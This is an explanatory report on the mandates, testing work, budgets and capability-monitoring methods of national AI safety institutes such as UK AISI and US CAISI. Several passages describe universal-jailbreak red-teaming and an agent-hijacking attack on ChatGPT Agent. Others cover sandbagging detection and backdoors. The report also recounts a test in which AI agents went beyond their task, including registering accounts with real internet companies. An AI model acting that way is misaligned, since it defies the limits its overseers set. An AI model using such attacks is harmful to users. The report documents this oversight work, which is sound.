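# The mandates of national AI safety institutes, including defensive monitoring of AI capability growth

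## What is a national AI safety institute?

A national AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and reports its findings to ministers, companies and sometimes the public. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) described those two and Japan's as technical government bodies with a clear remit for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. The names vary and keep changing. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute is now called CAISI. An institute's mandate, meaning the functions, scope, powers, reporting line and resources its government gives it, is therefore more informative than its name.

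A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. The newest version of a popular chatbot usually runs on one, but the model it used three years ago no longer qualifies. The UK government conceded in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper for AISI, that the term is contested.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. A small example is asking a chatbot in fifty different wordings how to pick a neighbour's lock, and counting the refusals. Even if the chatbot refuses all fifty, a fifty-first wording might work, which is one reason the UK government was right to define evaluations as a way to understand a system and not as a pass/fail test. Pre-deployment testing is evaluation of a model before its release, while the developer can still fix problems before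 they reach the public.

Monitoring means repeatedly collecting and interpreting evidence about AI capability and risk, without the power to order a developer to act. An institute that puts the fifty questions to every leading chatbot each quarter and plots the refusals is monitoring. In 2026, for example, the AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, matched the cyber skills of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, and a single test could not have shown that it was narrowing.

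Regulation means binding rules on AI developers or users, backed by penalties or the power to stop an activity. For example, a law that fines a company when its chatbot explains how to pick a lock is regulation, regardless of who tested the chatbot.

### Why governments wanted their own testers

In June 2023, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology employed roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience in the field and had paused a PhD to take the job. These figures come from the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the government team that later became AISI.

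In the founding paper, the UK government wrote that few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, that developers did most of that work internally, and that outsiders could not verify the results. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, complained that the companies were "marking their own homework". Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, gave two reasons: developers compete to build the best models fastest, and even they don't always understand what their models could become capable of. The second reason would apply even if every developer were honest.

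Some of the testing also requires secret knowledge. To judge whether a model's answers would help someone build a chemical weapon, a tester has to know which steps are hard and which mistakes usually stop people, and states keep much of that knowledge to themselves. Sunak and the founding paper both concluded that only governments could do this part of the work. The Taskforce accordingly put the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, on its advisory board, alongside academic AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of CAISI, made much the same argument for the American institute in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), a public interview at a Washington think tank. She said the institute could draw on the defence and intelligence agencies for cyber expertise and on the health, energy and homeland security departments for expertise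 on biological risks.

Kelly's interviewer, Gregory Allen, asked why testing shouldn't be left to industry and academia, since companies want customers and customers prefer safe products. Kelly answered that the stakes were high and the pace fast, that protecting national security and public safety is a core job of government, and that laboratories and nonprofits were each producing their own standards, with nobody to set a common one. The national security part of this answer is the most persuasive, because customers may leave if a chatbot gives them bad advice, but they have no particular reason to notice or care if it helps someone else plan an attack.

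Another reason Sunak preferred testers to laws, at least at the start, was that ministers could hardly write sensible rules for something they did not yet understand. An institute could therefore be a first step towards regulation or a substitute for it, and the founders left open which it would be.

### From Bletchley Park outwards

The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023 and backed with an initial £100 million. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak promised on 26 October to set up the world's first AI safety institute, a week before he hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The taskforce became the institute on 2 November, the summit's second day, and kept its chair, Ian Hogarth, and its research team.

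Twenty-eight countries, including the US and China, signed the summit's declaration on AI safety, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). A smaller group, which did not include China, agreed to collaborate on testing the next generation of models before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the record of the closing session, lists ten countries, the European Union and ten AI companies (counting Google and Google DeepMind separately) in this group. The companies welcomed the idea. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called government capacity "to measure and monitor" models critical, in a statement included in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The testing agreement was voluntary, but Bracknell News' *AI Safety Institute will make UK global hub, Rishi Sunak says* reports that the prime minister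 conceded that "binding requirements" would probably have to follow.

The United States announced its own institute the same week. The U.S. Department of Commerce's press release *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Its first tasks closely resembled NIST's existing work: developing standards for the safety, security and testing of models, developing standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and providing test environments that outside researchers could use. The British institute had the same name but a somewhat different job from the beginning, because its founders made running their own evaluations the top priority.

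Japan followed in February 2024. That May, ten countries and the EU endorsed the creation of such institutes, and an international network of them, in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). By July 2026 the network had ten members, including Kenya and the EU, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, say ten countries besides Britain have similar organisations. Such counts depend on what qualifies as an institute. Araujo and colleagues included the EU's AI Office and a Singaporean research centre, though neither was called an AI safety institute and the AI Office is a regulator.

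In November 2023, the German government said it was "interestedly taking notice" of the launch of Britain's institute, but it did not formally decide to set up its own until 8 June 2026. Two months later, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) still treated the new body's scope, pay, legal form and location as open questions.

### The seven choices in a mandate

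Any government in Germany's position has to decide which risks its institute covers, which functions it performs, what powers it holds, what access it has to models, where it sits in government, who receives its findings, and what funding and staff it gets.

An institute's mandate can cover a very wide range of risks. AISI's original scope included biased outputs, disinformation, cyber-attacks, biological weapons and the possibility that people lose control of an AI system altogether. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critical study of AI governance, the mandate has since shifted twice in 15 months towards national security and no longer covers bias and discrimination. Other governments have added aims that have little to do with risk. CFG's *The AI Safety Institute Network*, a think tank's survey of these bodies, notes that the EU's AI Office and Singapore's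 centre must also promote innovation and the adoption of AI, which may conflict with safety.

An institute's functions are the work its staff do on those risks, which may include testing models, carrying out research, writing guidance for developers, or passing information between companies and governments. Not every institute does all of these. Japan's institute announced early on that it would do no research and development itself, and Araujo and colleagues expected it to build on evaluations from abroad.

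The British institute's founders said explicitly that it was "not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and would take no responsibility for decisions to release one. Araujo and colleagues think this restraint helped the early institutes because it kept them small and out of political fights. They also suggest that companies cooperated partly because they feared tougher enforcement if they refused. That is plausible, but it would mean the cooperation depends on a threat that a later government may not want to make. By contrast, the EU's AI Office has its own enforcement powers under the AI Act.

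Access to models is different from power over them. A law could give an institute the right to examine every new model but no say over its release. AISI has neither that right nor any say over releases. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that, as of November 2026, it could not compel any company to share a model. They write that in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. The timing and depth of access also matter, since a tester who gets a model two days before launch will learn less than one who has it for a month.

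An institute's place in government affects whose expertise it can borrow and who can interfere with it. In 2024 AISI sat directly in the science department, CAISI in NIST, a standards agency under the Commerce Department, and Japan's institute in a technology agency under the economy ministry. Kelly regarded NIST's long scientific record as an advantage. AISI has no basis in legislation, so ministers can change its scope without a new law from Parliament.

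Founding documents tend to be vague about who receives an institute's findings. The UK government promised to share AISI's results "appropriately" with policymakers, regulators, companies, foreign partners and the public, which leaves nearly everything to discretion. Publication is one of several routes used in practice. On 30 November 2026 AISI posted de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on its website, where anyone can read what its two directors wrote. A test result that shows how to get round a model's safeguards would be poorly suited to publication.

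Finally, the institutes differ in money and staff. The British taskforce received an initial £100 million, while Araujo and colleagues put CAISI's funding at $10 million for 2024/2025 and its staff at around a dozen. AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues found that only the British institute had published significant work on concrete evaluations. Money probably isn't the whole explanation, since CAISI had been busy writing guidance, but a dozen people cannot do much work on both guidance and evaluations.

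Suppose two invented countries, Arland and Belmar, each open an "AI Safety Institute" in the same week.

| Choice | Arland | Belmar |
|---|---|---|
| Risks in scope | Cyber-attacks and biological weapons | Everything from unfair hiring software to loss of control |
| Functions | Tests new models | Investigates complaints, tests suspect models and writes guidance |
| Powers | None; it can only advise | Can fine developers and order a model off the market |
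| Access to models | Early, by voluntary agreement with five companies | A legal right, from the day of release |
| Place in government | Security ministry | Consumer protection agency |
| Who receives findings | The prime minister and the intelligence services, in secret | Everyone, in a report twice a year |
| Money and staff | £80 million a year, 200 people | £3 million a year, 15 people |

Now a company prepares to release a model that is very good at finding flaws in hospital software. Arland's testers discover this three weeks before the release, because the company has lent them the model, and the prime minister learns of it the same evening. The hospitals have time to repair their systems if someone decides to warn them. If the company refuses to wait, the model still comes out on schedule. Belmar's fifteen staff first see the model on release day, when a hundred complaints about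 hiring software are ahead of it in their queue. Once they reach it, they can order it off the market and publish their reasons, but by then attackers will have had several months to use it against hospitals.

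## What jobs are the institutes given?

The UK government gave AISI three core functions in 2023: evaluating advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and exchanging information with companies, researchers and other governments. Experts at a workshop also saw the institutes as developers of standards, according to *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024). By late 2026 institutes were also advising ministers, assessing foreign models and dealing with incidents.

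### What the staff do

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, describes several testing techniques. The cheapest is to ask a model many questions and have a second model grade the answers against a marking scheme written by experts. Testers also give the model software tools and set it a longer task, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Experts in a field such as biology may try to get dangerous help from the model. In an uplift study, which is slow and expensive, testers compare how well people do a task with the model's help against how well others do it with ordinary tools such as internet search.

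The institutes share their test results with the developer and with officials, and sometimes with the public. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. UK AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, but safeguards are improving. For some kinds of malicious request, AISI found that one model took experts 40 times as much effort to break as a model released six months earlier.

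Research staff work on problems that more testing won't solve, such as how to keep an AI system under control or how to detect sandbagging, which is when a system deliberately underperforms in a test. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a comparison of ten methods for detecting sandbagging and an October 2026 study of open-weight protein models. The study found that filtering the models' training data is an effective safeguard but may not survive further training. AISI also funds outside research. Its Alignment Project had £27 million from AISI and its partners by February 2026 and was funding 60 projects. The founding paper limited AISI's research to topics that universities and companies can't or won't take on, which seems sensible for a body with far less money than the companies.

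The institutes write guidelines so that others can use what their testers have learned. The international network of institutes completed its first in July 2026. According to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the document tells outside evaluators how to define what they are testing for, choose benchmarks, get the best performance out of a model and keep proper logs, so that readers can compare results from different evaluators. American guidelines have a wider audience. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) notes that NIST published a second draft of its advice on the misuse of powerful models in January 2025, and that more than 280 organisations belonged to a consortium working on such documents. AISI also gives away its testing software and invites other organisations to use it as a blueprint for "building their own AISI".

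Information sharing is a separate job because companies can't easily warn each other about a dangerous flaw. They guard trade secrets, and competition law limits what rivals may tell one another. The British founders therefore suggested that AISI could act as a trusted intermediary. In the United States, CAISI is the industry's main point of contact in government for testing. It also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from different agencies who give feedback on evaluations. Little of the information shared is public, so it is hard to say how well the sharing works.

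The institutes also draw on all of this work to advise ministers. UK AISI calls this "state awareness", which means telling British officials, the US government and national security partners where frontier AI stands so that they can act in time. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, complained in 2026 that briefings in Washington were infrequent and "high-level and sanitized" because nobody had the staff to answer harder questions. Even good advice may have no effect. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes a model that CAISI seems to have tested days before it went offline, with little apparent influence on what happened.

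The foreign models that the institutes assess are mostly Chinese. Officials want to know whether these models contain backdoors (hidden weaknesses planted on purpose) and how far they are behind American models, which bears on export controls. Testers can assess open-weight models without an agreement with the developer. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability.

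Helping with incidents is the least developed of these jobs. IFP describes a planned American centre where banks, utilities and other critical companies would report AI-enabled attacks so that the others could patch the same weakness. CAISI would help set up the centre and analyse the reports.

AISI's best-documented incident began in one of its own tests. On 25 July 2026 it started a routine cyber evaluation with live internet access and some of the models' safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI (2026), AISI told the AI agents which simulated networks to attack but not how they could use the open internet. AISI later identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the test. Two involved an OpenAI model, which among other things registered accounts with real internet companies. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within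 about an hour and told OpenAI on 3 August. A government that wants its institute to handle incidents should also decide who investigates incidents the institute causes.

### One test, from agreement to fix

In 2025 AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against people seeking help with biological weapons. The fullest account, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), comes from OpenAI itself.

The work rested on a voluntary agreement. As of 2024, AISI usually does much of the work before the model arrives. Staff write down the methods, the scoring rules and a draft of the report, and research directors and outside advisers review them. This practice, which scientists call preregistration, makes it harder to fit the method to the result and saves time when a launch is close. AISI also gives each company and each pre-deployment test a code name, and restricts the details to staff who need them.

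Testing started in May. OpenAI provided unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. The testers could also read the reasoning that OpenAI's automated safety monitors generate when assessing a conversation. OpenAI switched off some defences so that AISI could test the others separately, and it disabled the system that bans abusive accounts.

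The AISI team then looked for universal jailbreaks, which are general methods of getting around a model's safeguards rather than tricks that work for a single question. The two teams met about once a week, and AISI filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some reports identified configuration errors that let malicious content in or out of the product without triggering moderation. OpenAI responded by changing the product, tightening its enforcement or retraining the classifiers that flag dangerous content, and AISI then attacked the new version. This continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and the August release of GPT-5.

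By the end, a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and set off so many moderation flags that a real attacker would probably have lost the account before succeeding. OpenAI reports that AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. That is believable, and NIST also says the two institutes' joint work led to concrete security improvements. The safeguards may still have been too weak. AISI wrote in 2024 that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker might.

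CAISI tested a different part of ChatGPT Agent. Early access helped its staff understand the system, and they later attacked the released version. They found two vulnerabilities that they at first thought were useless to an attacker. Then they combined them with agent hijacking, which means feeding an AI agent text that it mistakes for instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computers that the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them, but the product was already public.

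A longer window before release would help. AISI's 2024 schedule suggests that a model that needs every stage of testing could easily take more than a month. Automated tests take one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting. If they point to a jump in a dangerous capability, manual testing takes another week or two. If those results are also alarming, full expert testing can take several more weeks.

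### Where the jobs conflict

The jobs mostly support each other. Research improves testing, because an institute that can't detect sandbagging (a model deliberately underperforming) can't fully trust its own evaluations. Testing in turn gives the people who write guidelines and brief ministers information that didn't come from a company.

UK AISI attacks companies' safeguards both to inform governments about the risks and to help developers strengthen their systems, according to its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. A team that has spent three months helping to repair a safeguard is not a detached judge of it. The team also depends on the developer's goodwill for access to the next model, which gives it a reason to be lenient. There is no public evidence that this has softened any finding, though outsiders would struggle to tell if it had.

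An institute's advisory role can also conflict with its independence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported in November that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the administration might alter or mute the centre's findings, while others thought that being closer to the president would bring it prominence and money, and both could happen.

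The agency that sets a standard may not be the right one to check models against it. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard for cyber capability and decides which models count as "covered frontier models" under it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres take no money from the developers and already have secure facilities and staff with security clearances.

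### One body or three?

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) goes further and proposes dividing the work among separate institutions. The article, published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), responds to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July 2026 proposed an American standards body for frontier AI. He based the idea on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees stockbrokers under a federal regulator's supervision. Companies would submit their models to the body up to thirty days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling them in the United States.

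Nguyen and colleagues want to separate three functions, both in structure and in funding:

- **Safety specifications** define what "safe" and "tested" mean. No money from AI companies should go into writing them.
- **Infrastructure** is the shared equipment and software for running tests. Companies can pay for this, through an engineering body such as MLCommons, and every evaluator can then use it, which makes results comparable.
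- **Evaluation** is the testing itself. It should go to institutions with a record of serving the public interest. RAND, which has decades of experience with classified research, might work with the Center for Democracy & Technology, which specialises in civil rights.

Nguyen and colleagues worry most about AI companies funding their own examiner. Credit-rating agencies took fees from the companies whose debt they rated, and the 2008 financial crisis ruined public trust in that arrangement. An examiner funded by AI companies might likewise be too lenient. FINRA tries to address this problem by having more public governors than industry ones on its board, but Nguyen and colleagues doubt that this is enough, since public members can acquire conflicts of interest too.

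This is a good argument against letting the industry fund a single regulator. It is much weaker against AISI or CAISI, which are mainly publicly funded. But the Federation's point that people who write a test are badly placed to notice its errors still applies to both institutes.

The best argument for keeping everything in one body is that so few people can do the work. Nguyen and colleagues themselves call talent the scarcest resource. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* reports that federal pay scales top out around $250,000, a fraction of what industry offers. Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* adds that federal hiring rules make it hard to recruit quickly. CAISI is small, but Transformer reports that it has a reputation for some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.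 If that talent were split among three bodies, perhaps none could repeat the attack on ChatGPT Agent, which took cybersecurity and machine-learning specialists working together. Several evaluators would also mean several sets of access agreements and more places from which a spy could steal an unreleased model.

A small institute that only gives advice should probably keep a single staff and let outsiders check a sample of its work. Once a bad result can keep a model off the market, companies have far more to gain from a lenient specification, and separate staff become worth the expense.

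### A larger mandate: CAISI+

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged "CAISI+" that would stay in the Commerce Department and take on more jobs, with separate directorates for evaluation, emergency response and research.

CAISI+'s evaluation directorate would test models for dangerous capabilities, deception, power-seeking and potential use as weapons. The research directorate would work on keeping AI systems reliable and under control. The main change is the emergency response role. CAISI+'s director would by law be the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council. The director could put threat assessments into the president's daily intelligence briefing, call emergency meetings of the Council's senior committees and issue "Critical AI Threat Warnings". These powers would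 stop officials from ignoring the testers, but they would also make a false alarm much more harmful.

The Federation estimates that the centre would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. The plan calls for 80–150 technical staff and a highly secure computing facility with no connection to outside networks. The centre would need this facility because some tests require it to hold a copy of the model itself, which foreign states would like to steal. The facility could be modest, since the Federation cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough. Without it, CAISI+ could not safely host the most sensitive models, which the Federation concedes would severely limit the centre's evaluations. Until the facility is ready, the centre could borrow classified computers from the Department of Energy's laboratories.

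### What would $84 million buy?

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a long list of tasks for CAISI. IFP estimated that these would cost $84 million a year, while it says CAISI had roughly $15 million in fiscal year 2026. IFP assumed a salary of $195,200 for everyone and multiplied it by 1.8 to cover other employment costs, for a total of about $351,000 per person. Dividing each task's budget by that figure gives the number of people IFP assumed it would need.

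| Task | Cost per year | Implied staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bring frontier AI experts into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitor AI continuously and run evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Distribute findings, shape international standards, coordinate with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Support staff, overhead, contracts and computing | $32 million | – |
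| **Total** | **$84 million** | **148, plus support staff** |

IFP adds 10% to staff costs for overhead, then 10% of the result for contracts and 8% for computing. The total implies a little under $6 million for computing, about $7 million for contracts and about $6.5 million for overhead. That leaves nearly $13 million for managers and support staff, or about one of them for every four specialists, though IFP says it assumed one for every six to ten. With one for every six, the total would fall to about $79 million, so the estimate seems to have a little slack.

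IFP's other assumptions mostly make its cost estimate too low. IFP admits that a flat salary is too low for senior technical staff. If all 148 specialists earned $250,000, the total would rise to about $103 million, and CAISI would still pay much less than the companies.

The computing budget looks small too. AISI reported in 2026 that standard evaluations limit how much computing power an AI agent may use, and that raising the limit changes the capability they measure. Tripling CAISI's computing budget would add about $11 million. IFP's breakdown has no line for a secure facility like the one in the CAISI+ plan.

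I find no support for IFP's most doubtful assumption, that tests "can run for many years before needing major updates".

Nguyen and colleagues point out that benchmarks saturate: models come to solve nearly everything in them, so the tests can no longer measure how much better the next model is. By early May 2026, two models had already completed one of AISI's multi-step cyber-attack simulations from start to finish. Saturation matters for the budget because IFP expects the 70 people who build tests to move to other work, such as running them, once the first set is complete. If half of them had to keep building tests and CAISI hired others to do that other work, the cost would rise by about $16 million a year.

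IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on testing if it spent the same share of its government budget as Britain does. That figure is weak evidence of how much the United States needs to spend, since evaluating a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

IFP thinks that with $26 million CAISI could run its core tests on new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, write basic standards and do some research on foreign competition. It would have little capacity to help build the incident-reporting centre, and could not add AI incidents to industry's response standards or protect companies' AI secrets from theft.

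## How can an institute track the growth of AI capability?

In 2021, two years before the first AI safety institutes, Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark published *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. They wanted governments to continually measure the capabilities and effects of AI systems, so that officials could govern the technology with better information and notice new threats quickly. Clark had recently co-founded Anthropic, which is now one of the companies the institutes monitor.

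Capability accumulation is the growth of what AI systems can do, and of the computing power, people and automation that drive it. An institute can track it by monitoring the chips, data centres and training compute that companies use, the results of successive models on the same tests, the share of AI research that AI does, and the progress of foreign and open-weight models.

### Chips, data centres and training compute

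Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. An institute can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips by the top speed of each, the time they run and the average fraction of that speed they reach. Suppose a company runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. If each chip can do 10^15 operations per second and averages 40% of that, the training run takes about 3 × 10^26 operations.

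Tracking inputs could alert a government to a big training run well before there is a model to test, because a large data centre needs land, electricity and months of construction. However, the numbers are hard to get. When researchers for AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, studied whether larger models are more persuasive, they did not know the true size of the companies' own models and had to use estimates from the research group Epoch AI.

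IFP's 2026 report on automated AI research proposes several ways to improve this tracking. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers American export controls, would track sales of US chips. Intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor another country's computing power without its cooperation. CAISI and the industry would together develop technology for verifying how developers use their chips, and would coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. These recommendations suggest that the US government can't yet do much of this.

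Even exact figures for computing power would be only a rough guide to capability. AISI attributes recent progress to better algorithms and data as well as more computing power, and notes that the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability has fallen quickly. A threshold set at a fixed number of operations will therefore miss more and more of the models it was meant to catch. In the persuasion study, further training aimed at persuasiveness had a larger effect than increasing model size, and small open models with this training could rival much larger ones.

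Chips also matter after training, because a model can often solve harder problems if it has more computing power. A count of chips does not show whether a company is using them to serve customers, train a new model or run experiments. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends that companies report how they divide their research spending. These reports would be a useful addition to the chip count.

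### The same tests, model after model

The Trends Report draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems. Unless otherwise noted, AISI ran each task ten times on each model, since a model that succeeds once may fail on the next attempt. It then plotted the best score any model had reached by each date.

Models' scores on AISI's tests rose quickly between 2023 and 2025. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of the cyber tasks that AISI considers apprentice level, and two years later the best models completed half of them. The success rate on software tasks that take a person at least an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% in mid-2025. AISI also tests the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as buying computing power from a cloud provider. The best model of early 2023 scored below 5% on 11 of these tests, and by summer 2025 two models scored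 above 60%.

Percentage scores are easy to understand, but they stop being useful once models score near the maximum on a test. They also depend on the mix of tasks, so 50% on one test may reflect a very different level of capability from 50% on another. The length of the tasks a model can complete is more useful for following a trend, because in principle it can keep growing.

### The doubling time of cyber skills

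A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a given probability, measured by the time a human expert would need rather than the time the model takes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability. This means the model should succeed four times out of five on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided that they resemble the ones in the test.

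The tasks came from AISI's "narrow cyber suite". In each one, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained target, using skills such as attacking websites or reverse engineering (taking a program apart to learn how it works). AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Each model could read and write at most 2.5 million tokens (small pieces of text) per task, which limited how long it could keep working. AISI estimated each model's 80% horizon from its success rates across all tasks, then fitted an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date.

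In February 2026, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem step by step before they answer. In November 2025, AISI had estimated eight months.

Some of that difference may come from the choice of period, since the curve in the Trends Report goes back to 2023. This choice can change the result a great deal, so a minister who is given a doubling time should ask which years it covers. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the safety research firm Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. IFP cites a doubling time of roughly seven months for software engineering, while AISI calculated 4.2 months for the period since late 2024, using results from METR, the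 research non-profit whose method AISI and Lyptus both adopted.

The recent acceleration is probably real. AISI's estimate of the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, and three groups using different tasks all find a doubling time of four to six months for recent models. But the groups all use much the same method, so any flaw in it would affect all their estimates. One weakness is that the time people take to do a task is an imperfect measure of its difficulty for a model, since models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly and easily complete others that people find hard.

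Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than either doubling time would have predicted. AISI could not say how much better, because its suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same with five of them, and with the sixth once AISI removed the token cap. In May, AISI was unsure whether these models were an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend. It seems to have been firmer in its November letter to the prime minister. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports that the letter described the strongest models since February as improving even faster.

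Capability has also grown on harder tests. AISI's cyber ranges are simulated company networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack from start to finish. In December 2025 AISI wrote that models still struggled with realistic attacks like these. By May 2026 a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed both of the ranges then in use. It finished the 32-step "The Last Ones" in six attempts out of ten and "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in three out of ten. An earlier version of the same model had not completed "Cooling Tower", so an institute that plans its testing around product launches could miss such gains. Both networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them, so these results don't show that it could break into a well-defended one.

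### How much warning does this give?

If a time horizon doubles every d months, its length after t months is

T(t) = T0 × 2^(t/d)

where T0 is the horizon today. With d = 5, a year multiplies the horizon by 2^(12/5), or about 5.3.

Suppose the best model can reliably do two-hour tasks, and a government's experts think a model that could reliably do ten-hour tasks would seriously endanger hospitals. If this time horizon doubles every five months, it will reach ten hours in 5 × log2(5) = 11.6 months. If testing the models takes three months and preparing the hospitals' defences takes another six, that leaves 2.6 months for everything else, including getting funding. If the horizon doubles every four months instead, only about nine days are left.

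| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time until fivefold growth | Left after 9 months of testing and preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 18.6 months | 9.6 months |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 11.6 months | 2.6 months |
| 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 10.9 months | 1.9 months |
| 4 months | 8 times | 9.3 months | 0.3 months |

The three and six months are only illustrative, but the table shows why the fall in AISI's estimate from eight months to 4.7 matters. A government planning in November 2025 would have thought it had more than nine months to spare, and by February it would have had less than two.

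The institute can use the same formula to decide when to raise the alarm. If testing and preparation take nine months and d = 5, they have to begin when the horizon reaches the dangerous level divided by 2^(9/5), or about 3.5. For a ten-hour threshold, that is just under three hours. With d = 4 it is about two hours, so in this example the institute should already be raising the alarm. The models cannot yet do what people are worried about at that point, so the warning will look premature to anyone who isn't used to exponential growth. Governments can also save time by starting on defences before testing is complete, which seems wise when most of the defences (patching old software, for example) would be worth having anyway.

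AISI calls its exponential curve an imperfect model and warns that it is neither a prediction nor a fixed law. The ten-hour threshold is even less reliable, because nobody knows exactly how much harm corresponds to a given task length.

### How much AI research does AI do?

The formula assumes that d stays the same, but d might change if AI systems speed up the work of building their successors. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems. AISI's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, reserves the term for the end of that process, when humans no longer need to intervene, and calls the earlier stages "AI R&D automation". AISI worries that a speed-up could outpace the ability to measure capabilities, assess risks and develop safeguards. It also thinks progress could slow.

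AI companies are the main source of figures on capability growth. According to GovAI, Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

An institute should treat the 26% with some care because it is an estimate based on ratings from Anthropic's own models, as the company explained in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. It is also unclear what total a share of research should be measured against. If AI agents run a thousand small experiments that no person would have bothered with, the AI share of all experiments rises sharply, even though people are doing the same work as before. Two companies could easily report different percentages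 for the same situation, so an institute would need a common definition before it could compare them.

AI can do a large share of research work without making progress much faster. Suppose AI does 26% of the work instantly and people do the other 74% at their old pace. The work then takes 74% as long, so research is about 1.35 times as fast. At 90% it would be ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Most of the speed-up comes from automating the last few tasks, so a monitor should pay close attention to which tasks people still do. The real gain could be smaller, because experiments would still need chips and time. It could also be larger, because companies can copy an AI researcher. GovAI says that only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions.

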